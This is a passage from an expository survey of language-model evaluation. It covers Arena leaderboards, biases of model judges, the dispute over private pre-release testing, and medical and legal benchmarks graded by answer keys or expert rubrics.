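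Style control has since become the norm for chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings in August 2025 because style affected votes differently for search.

Tone also affects votes. Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of responses, from very negative to very positive, and found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them. When Arena added tone and emoji to its regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

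AlpacaEval 2 makes a similar correction for its judge. It fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Dubois and colleagues, who designed the method in 2024, tested it by asking the baseline model to be brief or wordy. The correction narrowed the range of the model's win rates from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. This removes most of the reward for wordiness, though a model told to be brief still scores somewhat lower.

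None of these corrections can separate padding from useful detail. A response that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, so a regression on past votes may attribute part of the effect of quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomized trials to separate the two effects.

Style control also doesn't measure whether a response is true. Arena introduced a ranking that factors in accuracy in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. It labeled more than 2 million claims in models' responses and gave these labels a weight of 25% and votes the other 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes this ranking as optional, so the default ranking still doesn't factor in accuracy.

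### Biases of model judges

The order in which a judge reads two responses also affects its verdict. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer. Kohli randomized the order and instructed the judges to ignore it, but all nine still leaned toward the response labeled A.

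On clear-cut pairs like these, the effect can't be large for the best judge, which chose correctly 95.5% of the time. It could be larger when two responses are nearly equal, and those comparisons decide how leading models rank.

People have a similar bias. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site occasionally turns into a comparison. These voters favored the response on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression.

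Preference for a judge's own family is harder to prove, because a judge may favor its own responses simply because they are better. The olympiad proofs allow a check, because people also graded them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about equally lenient toward its own proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, giving back 22% of the points human graders had deducted from its own and 23% of those deducted from Gemini's. It overscored its own proofs by more points (11.9 versus 6.0) because they had lost about twice as many. Gemini gave back 44% of the points its own proofs had lost and 36% of those Claude's had lost, which suggests a small tilt toward itself, but six problems are too few to confirm it.

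The risk is still a good reason to avoid a judge related to one of the models being compared. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares every response with one of its own, so any preference for its own style would lower the win rates of all other models.

### The case for judges

Judges remain popular despite these faults because they are fast, cheap and agree with people fairly often. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena ratings. Evaluators can also use a judge on any prompts they choose, whereas a voting site depends on what its visitors ask.

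A judge with a high correlation across many models may still put two leading models in the wrong order, because the correlation can come largely from telling strong models from weak ones, which is easy. Arena found that general-purpose judges have trouble ranking models that are close in quality.

The simplest remedy for order bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A model whose responses always came first would win 60% of its comparisons against an equally good model, but judging both orders would bring this down to 50%. Swapping doubles the number of judgments and corrects only order bias. A judge that favors longer responses can still make the same mistake in both orders.

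### Nine judges, about two votes

Another remedy is a panel of judges, which should help if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli reported in a May 2026 paper that nine leading judges together count for only about two independent votes, a result Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*.

Most of Kohli's data comes from a simpler task than judging chat. The nine models, from seven companies, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority label. Kohli then measured how strongly the errors of every two judges were correlated and entered the average, φ, in a formula from survey statistics:

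**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)**

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges would count as nine votes if their errors were unrelated (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always made the same errors (φ = 1). The measured average φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. On the RewardBench pairs, which are much closer to chat evaluation, the average φ was 0.440, which gives 1.99 votes.

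More judges of the same kind would hardly help. With φ at 0.391, even an unlimited number of them would count as at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help either, since the two with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more alike.

The panel was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached 99.5%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that estimate.

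Some of the shared errors may not be errors. If the majority label for an ambiguous sentence pair is questionable, several good judges may reject it for the same good reason. Kohli tried to control for difficulty by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them, and most of the shortfall remained. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are difficult for models. The RewardBench result is better evidence on this point because its correct answers are more clear-cut, and it was slightly worse.

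A panel is still a sensible precaution for a team that can't tell which judge is best. Kohli notes that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found a panel of small models better than a single large judge, but that the study compared panels with the average judge. A team with a few hundred human labels can identify the best judge and may do better with it alone. On the olympiad proofs, for example, GPT-5.4 alone was about as accurate as the jury of three models.

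### Training a judge on people's votes

Human labels can also train a judge. On July 30, 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which uses a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which response people will prefer. AutoEval scores each response separately and converts the difference between two scores into a probability, which is used in place of a vote. The usual Bradley–Terry calculation combines these probabilities with real votes on other models. A new model gets a provisional rating in under an hour instead of several days.

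Arena reports that this reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 as judges. The company also trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ratings ranked these models in almost the same order as live votes did, with a correlation above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

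Testing on later models is sound because their responses were not in the reward model's training data. But the result shows only that the reward model predicts Arena votes well. If voters prefer long and cheerful responses, a reward model that predicts their votes accurately will score those responses highly too. It will also need retraining as voters' preferences and the models change.

Using a few human labels to correct an ordinary judge also has a limit. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is usually the case when evaluating a new leading model.

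### The dispute over Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in April 2025, when model developers already sought high Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues, several of them from Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, studied 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that companies could test several versions of a model under false names, see the ratings, and release only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions just before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 versions of its models. They found no private tests by academic labs.

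Testing many versions of a model helps a company get a higher rating in two ways. The highest of several ratings is partly luck, and the company can also find the version that voters actually like most. The two sides disagreed about how much luck raises the rating and whether choosing the version voters prefer is a problem.

The paper's simulations give inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena fairly objected in its reply that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated versions differ. If the versions' ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of only 27 points.

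Arena itself estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would produce a gain of 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. A rough calculation for 50 identical models gives a gain of 14 points, so luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of the size Arena estimated.

The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. A 17-point gap gives the higher score an expected win rate of only 52%. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, so a modest difference in rating could move a company several places in the ranking.

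Part of the argument over data was about definitions. Arena rejected the claim that open-source models had received only about 9% of the data and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. But the paper's 9% covers only fully open-source models, and it gives another 29.7% for models with public weights, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also pointed out that the experiment with Arena training data measured results on Arena-Hard, which uses a model as the judge, not live votes, so it does not show how much a company could gain on the site itself.

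On the second effect, Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is good. The writer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address the main problem, which is that companies can hide their other scores and this encourages them to game the system.

The Llama 4 case supports this objection. The version Meta listed on Arena was not the one people could download. Arena said in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the listed version for human preference. More votes would not have corrected the rating, because voters did like that version.

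The rules have changed several times since:

- In May 2025, LMArena (2025) confirmed that every company may test several versions. It began marking a score as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 at once, until 2,000 new votes came in after release. It also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had found 205 that had disappeared from comparisons, most of them without notice.
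- In July 2025, Arena improved its method of giving less weight to models that appear very often in comparisons.
- In September 2025, it extended the mark, now called "preliminary", to any model it had tested anonymously before release.
- By April 2026, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wanted a score listed at an early release had to confirm in writing that the model was identical to the one it would make public.

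These rules deal well with lucky scores and swapped models. But Arena does not set a low limit on the number of versions a company can test privately, and it does not publish every score. Singh and colleagues considered these the two most important changes to private testing. Companies can still test as many versions as Arena has room for, receive the results privately, and release the one that voters like best.

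## Medical and legal questions with one listed answer

A licensing exam's answer key marks one option as correct for each question, so scoring requires no votes or judge. The grader only has to work out which option the model chose and compare it with the key. The resulting percentage is harder to interpret, because a model can reach the right option through knowledge, elimination, memory or luck.

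### Medical exams and research papers

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most studies use only the English part, which has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, white blood cells in the urine and a negative culture. The model has to choose the most likely cause from lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis. To comply with fair-use rules, the team randomly removed one wrong option from each US question, leaving four, which makes the test slightly easier than the real exam.

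*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The questions average about 13 words, compared with more than 100 in MedQA. The correct answers for the official test set are not public, so studies usually report results on the 4,183 validation questions or a sample of them.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research papers, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces a heart rhythm disorder. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two medical students labeled 1,000 papers, one with access to the conclusion and one without, and then discussed their disagreements. Half of these papers form the test set.

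*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) distinguishes MedQA and MedMCQA, which require the model to rely on its own knowledge, from PubMedQA, which supplies the evidence in an abstract. Some studies, including *SEMA-RAG* (2026), remove the abstract, so the model has to search for evidence. Scores on the two versions of PubMedQA are not comparable. *SEMA-RAG* also counts 1,089 four-option medical questions in MMLU.

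### Contracts, court cases and the bar exam

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources. Legal professionals wrote some of the tasks and adapted others from existing datasets. Each task has at least 50 items, and the average is 563. In 112 tasks, the model chooses between two labels, usually yes and no. In one of these, it decides whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other's books. Another 35 tasks are multiple choice. Most of the material is American, and contracts make up a large part of it.

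*When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) introduced CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 questions that a program generated from court decisions. American judges often cite an earlier case and summarize its ruling in parentheses, beginning with the word "holding". The program removed these summaries and offered each one alongside four similar summaries from other cases, excluding any that were too similar to tell apart. A law student chose correctly 94% of the time. However, some questions require little legal knowledge. In the paper's example, the passage is about the unauthorized use of a restaurant's name, and only one of the five options mentions a trademark.

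*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combined CaseHOLD with six sets of classification tasks. In two of these, a model predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state violated, or allegedly violated. In the others, it sorts US Supreme Court opinions, EU laws, contract provisions and unfair terms of service into categories. The benchmark includes thousands of training examples for each task because models at the time needed them. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) tested a chat model by turning 1,000 items from each set into instructions that listed the possible labels.

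Researchers have also used multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam for years. Zheng and colleagues cite an early result in which a small language model scored 32.8% after training on such questions and 36.1% with additional pretraining on court cases.

### Comparing probabilities or reading a letter

The same model can get different scores depending on whether the grader compares the options' probabilities or reads the letter from a written response.

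Suppose the prompt for the question about painful urination ends with "Answer:". The model gives A (chlamydia, the correct answer) a 5% probability, D (syphilis) 8%, and B and C less. Most of the remaining probability goes to "The", because the model would normally answer in a full sentence. A program that compares only the four letters records D as the model's answer. If the model writes out a response instead, it may work through the test results, rule out syphilis and finish with A.

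Some programs compare the probabilities of the options' full text, so an option's length can affect which one is chosen. Suppose one option has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The first has the higher total probability (0.25 versus 0.13), but the second has the higher average per token. A program will choose the second only if it adjusts for length.

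The two methods also treat failure differently. Comparing probabilities always produces an option, so even a model with no relevant knowledge scores near chance. A written response may contain no readable answer, which is why base models scored far below chance on GPQA. Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, also fell far below chance on LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks, averaging 3.9% where random guessing would score about 50%. Guha and colleagues attribute its low scores to outputs such as blank spaces and random characters.

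A simple extraction rule can record the wrong answer even when the response is clear. *RAmBLA* (2024) takes the first "yes" or "no" in a response to a PubMedQA question and marks the response as null if it has neither. That rule would record "There is no doubt that the answer is yes" as a no.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 28 setups on MedQA in October. Thirteen were *decision models*, which return a choice and a probability for each option, and they scored between 67.7% and 89.1%. The other 15 used ordinary language models that wrote a letter, and they scored between 78.3% and 96.9%. Because the two groups contain different systems, the gap is weak evidence about the scoring methods. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was available in both forms, but it isn't known whether the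 two have the same weights.

Freyer and colleagues' results show how much unusable responses can lower a score. When a response failed or was cut off, they sent the question again up to ten times before counting it as wrong. GLM-5 scored 89.7% on its first attempts and 95.0% after the retries. They did not retry valid but wrong answers, so the gain of about five points came entirely from questions the model had first failed to answer in a usable form.

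### Exact match and balanced accuracy

LegalBench scores short legal classifications by exact match. The grader compares the text before the response's first line break with the stored label. For tasks that ask the model to extract words from a text, the grader removes differences in capitalization, punctuation and tense before comparing.

Plain accuracy works badly on such tasks if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 100 contract clauses include 10 that give a right to an audit and 90 that don't. A model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without reading anything. LegalBench therefore uses *balanced accuracy*, which gives each label equal weight:

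**balanced accuracy = (share of "yes" items answered correctly + share of "no" items answered correctly) / 2**

| Model | Correct on the 10 "yes" items | Correct on the 90 "no" items | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Makes some mistakes on both | 8 | 81 | 89% | 85% |

The second model is far more useful, although its plain accuracy is a point lower. A balanced accuracy of 50% on a yes/no task is no better than guessing. Incite-7B-Base, an early open model, gave the same answer to every item on nine of the issue-spotting tasks and averaged 50.1% for that category.

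Balanced accuracy can hide a high rate of false alarms. The second model in the table scores 85%, but 9 of the 17 clauses it flags are false alarms. The score is also noisy when one label is rare. If only five of a task's 50 items are "yes", each of those five is worth 10 points.

PubMedQA's labels are uneven too, with 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. Always answering "yes" gets about 55% accuracy but only 33% balanced accuracy. The PubMedQA paper recommends reporting macro-F1 alongside accuracy. The F1 for a label combines the share of items with that label that the model identifies and how often the model is correct when it gives that label. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three labels, and always answering "yes" gets about 24%.

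### Taking the options away

Doctors seeing patients don't get a list of four possible diagnoses that is certain to include the right one. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) measured how much such a list helps models. It tested 12 models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice cases for the US medical licensing exam. The models answered once with the options and once without them. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the answers given without options matched the answer key.

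Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the answer options to 50.9% without them. Individual models dropped by about 24 to 40 points, and MedGemma 4B and 27B, two Google models specialized in medicine, dropped the most. Larger models led smaller ones from the same company by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, so the usual format makes small models look closer to large ones.

Lucky guesses account for only about 6 points of the 31-point drop, because a model that could answer 76% of the questions without guessing, and guessed on the rest, would score 82%. The judge seems reliable, since an outside expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, though the expert was a veterinarian and the sample was small.

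Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score comes from the ability to rule out some options or recognize the right one. That is probably true, but some questions make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, and the key lists only one of the many true statements about that tooth. Options also show how specific an answer should be. The 31 points therefore probably overstate how much the models depend on hints.

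Other tests keep the answer options but change them. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) starts from more than 38,000 exam questions and alters 68% of them. In one alteration, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option, so a model that only remembers the right answer won't find it. In another, the model has to list all the correct statements instead of choosing a ready-made combination.

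The first alteration, which removes the right answer from the list, works well for factual questions but less well for those that ask for the *most likely* cause. Once the right diagnosis is gone, one of the remaining options becomes the most likely, and choosing it isn't clearly a mistake.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) makes the same substitution in MedQA. It also adds distracting text to the cases and expands the options to eight or nine. It tests only questions that the model answered correctly in a first round, so the score can only fall. A model that guessed every answer would drop from 100% on those questions to about 25% in a second round, even if the changes were harmless. Using nine options also lowers the score expected from guessing from 25% to 11%. A fair test needs a control, such as the same questions with the options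 reordered.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, test whether the MedGemma models change their answers when the options are shuffled, using all 4,183 MedMCQA validation questions. The medical content stays the same, so a change in the chosen answer must come from the order. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which models tended to choose particular option letters and changed their answers when the options were shuffled.

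### Remembered questions

These exams have been online for years, so models have probably seen many of the questions in training. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of questions and the weakest on 9.3%.

These reconstructions are weaker evidence of memory than they may seem. The judge accepted a reconstruction if it tested the same knowledge as the original, and the accepted ones contained only 18.5% of the original's words on average. A well-informed student who saw the names of three sexually transmitted infections could also guess what the question was about. The models that reconstructed the most questions were also the best at answering them, which either memory or knowledge would explain.

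The effect on scores appears small. With the options visible, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Part of that gap must be because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Every model also failed to reconstruct at least 73% of the questions, so memory of this kind can't explain most of a high score.

### Errors in the answer key

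Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for faulty answer keys among the 107 questions that all 12 models got wrong, out of 3,076 including PubMedQA. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. One PubMedQA item asks whether a common measure of daily functioning is, *alone*, an adequate way to assess the outcome for stroke patients. The listed answer is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no". Typing errors garbled some MedMCQA options.

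Models from different companies often make the same errors, as Kohli found with judges, so their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 107 questions and considered the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of them, and in 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No doctor checked these verdicts. Removing all 125 questions left the ranking of the 12 models unchanged, so the faulty questions seem to lower the highest possible score more than they distort comparisons.

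Freyer and colleagues found 108 MedQA questions that may refer to an image the models were not given. Excluding these questions changed no system's accuracy by more than about one percentage point, and the best score rose only from 96.86% to 96.91%.

### How much room is left

| Benchmark | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best of 14 models in Nananukul and Kejriwal | Human comparison | Questions all 12 models missed |
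|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.1% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA | 73.7% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 4.8% |
| PubMedQA | 81.2% | 81.6% | 78.0% | 8.4% |
| MedBullets | Not tested | 89.1% | None | 1.7% |

MedQA is saturated for leading models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% in Freyer and colleagues' test, missing only 40 of the 1,273 questions. Raising the reasoning effort of three other models changed their scores by −0.9 to +1.3 points, and no change was statistically significant. MedQA still separates small models, which scored from 67.5% to 94.0% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. Even the lowest score is above the exam's pass mark of about 60%.

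PubMedQA scores have hardly moved in three years. Disputed labels may be one reason, because it is often a matter of convention whether a cautious finding is labelled "yes" or "maybe". MedMCQA appears to have the most room for improvement, but the human figures in the table are rough guides. The 90% is the average mark of top candidates in the real exams, not their score on these questions, and the 78% comes from one person.

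For law, LegalBench's published scores date from 2023, so they don't show what current models can do. GPT-4 led every category, with averages from 59.2% for recalling legal rules to 89.9% for reaching the right conclusion.

### Work with patients and clients

A low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. A model that fails MedQA probably lacks knowledge it would need in a clinic, but passing shows only that it can handle cases someone has already prepared. Each question contains enough information to choose an answer. A real patient's records may not, so someone has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to wait. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a study that turned MedQA cases into step-by-step consultations and found that diagnostic accuracy could fall below a tenth of the original. The models in that study are old, so the drop may be different for newer ones.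 Doctors also have to explain their advice, which is why benchmarks such as HealthBench grade free-text answers against expert criteria.

A clinic also can't tell from a model's accuracy which answers to double-check. In Freyer and colleagues' test, a decision model called JEV was wrong on 1.7% of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, while another, Solar Decide Flash, was wrong on 12.8% of such answers. A hospital that skipped human review above that threshold would take a much larger risk with Solar Decide Flash than with JEV.

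Legal work resembles multiple-choice questions even less than medical work does. Guha and colleagues note that bar exams don't always resemble the ways people want to use language models. They limited their own benchmark, LegalBench, to questions with an objectively correct answer, but lawyers are often hired to argue questions that don't have one. A lawyer has to spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion, and a mistake at any step can invalidate the rest. LegalBench tests these steps separately.

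For some tasks, a person with legal training also read the models' explanations. In one case, a woman from Nebraska sued a woman from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can hear such a dispute only if the two sides are from different states and the amount is above $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court could not hear the case and gave the amount as one reason, but it also said the women didn't count as being from different states because they were "both from different states". An exact-match grader would still have given this response full marks.

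## Medical and legal answers graded against expert criteria

A lawyer would notice if the explanation in a legal answer contradicted itself, but experts are too slow and expensive to read every answer from every new model. Instead, they write a rubric for each question once, listing what a good answer should contain, and a judge checks every new response against it.

### From criteria to a percentage

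OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations.

Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), so a response can lose points for doing something it shouldn't. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the response meets. The score is the total of the points for those criteria divided by the sum of all the positive points, which is the most a response could earn.

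Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. A baby that young with a fever needs urgent medical care and should not get ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it.

| Criterion | Points | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks about feeding, breathing and wet diapers | +5 | Met | Not met |
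| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −8 | Met | Not met |
| **Total out of 20** | | **12 (60%)** | **12 (60%)** |

The two responses get the same score, although only the long one could harm the baby. *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring compensatory, because points for good advice can make up for points lost through bad advice. It instead sets a threshold that a response reaches only by covering enough of the criteria together. PhysicianBench, which tests work with electronic health records, is stricter still, because an attempt succeeds only if it passes both the program's checks of the records and the rubric.

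A one-line reply that gave the dose in plain language would score −6 out of 20, or −30%. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for law and finance, follows HealthBench in averaging such scores over all tasks before limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1. A few harmful responses can therefore cancel out the points from several good ones.

### Questions from clinicians

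HealthBench Professional, a later version, uses conversations that physicians had with a model about their own work. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the benchmark, says OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, covering 26 specialties and 50 countries. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7%. The best published score in May 2026 was 59.0%, from ChatGPT for Clinicians.

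Physicians miss more than half the points on a rubric that other physicians wrote, perhaps because doctors answering a colleague leave out what the colleague already knows, and any omission can lose points. The 15-point lead shows that ChatGPT's answers met more of the criteria, but it does not establish that they were better medical advice. OpenAI makes both the benchmark and the leading product, an arrangement that *MDIA* warns can create a conflict of interest.

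*MDIA* also reports a fault in OpenAI's public evaluation code, which passes only the user's last message to the model even though the rubric covers the whole conversation. A model could lose points for ignoring a patient's kidney disease when it never received the message that mentioned the disease.

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so HealthBench Professional has a score adjusted for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), a November benchmark collection, reports the adjusted score. Adjusted and unadjusted scores are not comparable, so a study has to state which one it uses.

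### Lawyers' questions and law exams

The legal half of PRBench has 500 tasks. People with law degrees wrote questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would really ask, and then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each. They gave each criterion one of six levels of importance, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10. One negative criterion takes points off for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed each task.

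The best of 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50% on the legal tasks and 37% on the harder half. The harder half was the 250 tasks with the lowest average scores across these same models, so the 37% was bound to be low. Overall scores also don't show the large differences between subjects. On a group of criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 64% and Grok-4 scored 16%.

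*LEXam* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) draws on 340 exams from the University of Zurich's law faculty. Its test set has 2,541 open questions in English and German, each with a reference answer written by a professor. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote one set of grading instructions for the whole benchmark, rather than weighted criteria for each question, and refined it in a pilot study. Three judges (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) compare each response with the professor's answer, and the lowest of their scores counts. This should limit how much a model gains from a judge that favors its own family.

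GPT-5 scored 70.2 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 and Llama-3.1-8B 10.0. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55.4, 12 points below its predecessor. The newer model may be worse at Swiss law exams, or it may lose points with these judges because of its style, such as writing shorter answers.

LEXam reports a judge's overall grade, while PRBench reports a percentage of weighted points, so GPT-5's 70.2 on LEXam doesn't mean that the exams are easier than PRBench's tasks. Neither set of scores includes models released after 2025. Akyürek and colleagues found that newer models did consistently better, so today's leading models would probably score higher.

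### Invented citations

A lawyer who relies on an invented statute or court decision can lose a case. LEXam's grading instructions require judges to penalize invented or incorrect statutory citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models repeatedly cited fictitious authorities. But the penalty is part of the overall score, so a score of 55 could come from a sound answer with a false citation or a weak answer with none. Measuring how often models invent citations would require a separate count.

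It would also require a reliable way to check them. A judge can easily confirm a citation that appears in the professor's answer. If the response cites a different provision, the judge may have to rely on memory to decide whether the provision exists and says what the response claims, and the judge may invent citations itself. Searching a legal database would be much safer.

Giving models a search tool does not always improve their answers either. On PRBench's harder legal tasks, web search raised o3's score from 35.2% to 39.8% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.7% to 25.5%. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to models relying too heavily on their sources and failing to give a coherent answer.

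### How often experts agree

To test PRBench's grading, experts and judges separately marked each criterion as met or not for two models' responses to 101 tasks. Akyürek and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two graders each mark 70% of the criteria as met. If they did this at random, they would agree on 58% of the criteria (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 83%, κ is (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.60.

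| Grader | Average κ with the experts | Average macro-F1 with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini, the judge PRBench uses | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two OpenAI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That is a reasonable argument for using them, but the standard is modest. With the proportions in the example, a κ of 0.60 means that two graders disagree about one criterion in six, or about three per response. GPT-4.1 is also HealthBench's judge. Akyürek and colleagues note that their macro-F1 figures are higher than those HealthBench reports, so GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on medical criteria was lower than the 0.802 in the table.

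Legal experts disagree about overall grades too. Three of them graded 50 LEXam answers from 0 to 10 without seeing one another's scores, and their grades differed by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues compared each expert's grades with the average of the other two experts' grades. The combined judges came closer to that average than the expert did on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

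This makes the combined judges a good substitute for any single expert. The result may slightly overstate how well they do, because the team used the same 50 answers to compare possible judges. It also doesn't show that the judges are right about difficult answers. Models' grades differed most from people's grades on the answers where the experts disagreed most.

### A judge who can't check the answer

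The wording of a criterion determines how much knowledge a judge needs to apply it. Applying "gives the correct deadline for an appeal" requires knowledge of the deadline, while "says that the deadline is 30 days" can be checked from the response alone. PRBench requires every criterion to contain the information needed to apply it, so the expert who writes the rubric supplies the legal knowledge instead of the judge.

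Some criteria still need judgment, and judges differ a lot in how well they apply them. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56%, little better than guessing, to 85%.

Another study in their survey compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models on medical criteria. The weak judge had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. Together, these errors would narrow the gap between strong and weak responses. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a response that meets 18 would score about 85% on average instead of 90%, and one that meets four would score about 27% instead of 20%, so a 70-point difference would shrink to 58 points.

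Training a model on the judge's verdicts can make those verdicts less reliable. As a model learned from the weak judge's scores, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

### What nobody wrote down

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. If the long response about the feverish baby also recommended an ice bath, it would lose no points, because no criterion covers ice baths.

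Expert review of a rubric can easily miss such gaps. For PRBench, independent experts reviewed each finished criterion and agreed with 93.9% of them, which leaves only about one disputed criterion per task. But this figure covers only criteria already on the list. An expert could agree with all 17 criteria for a question and not notice that the most important one is missing.

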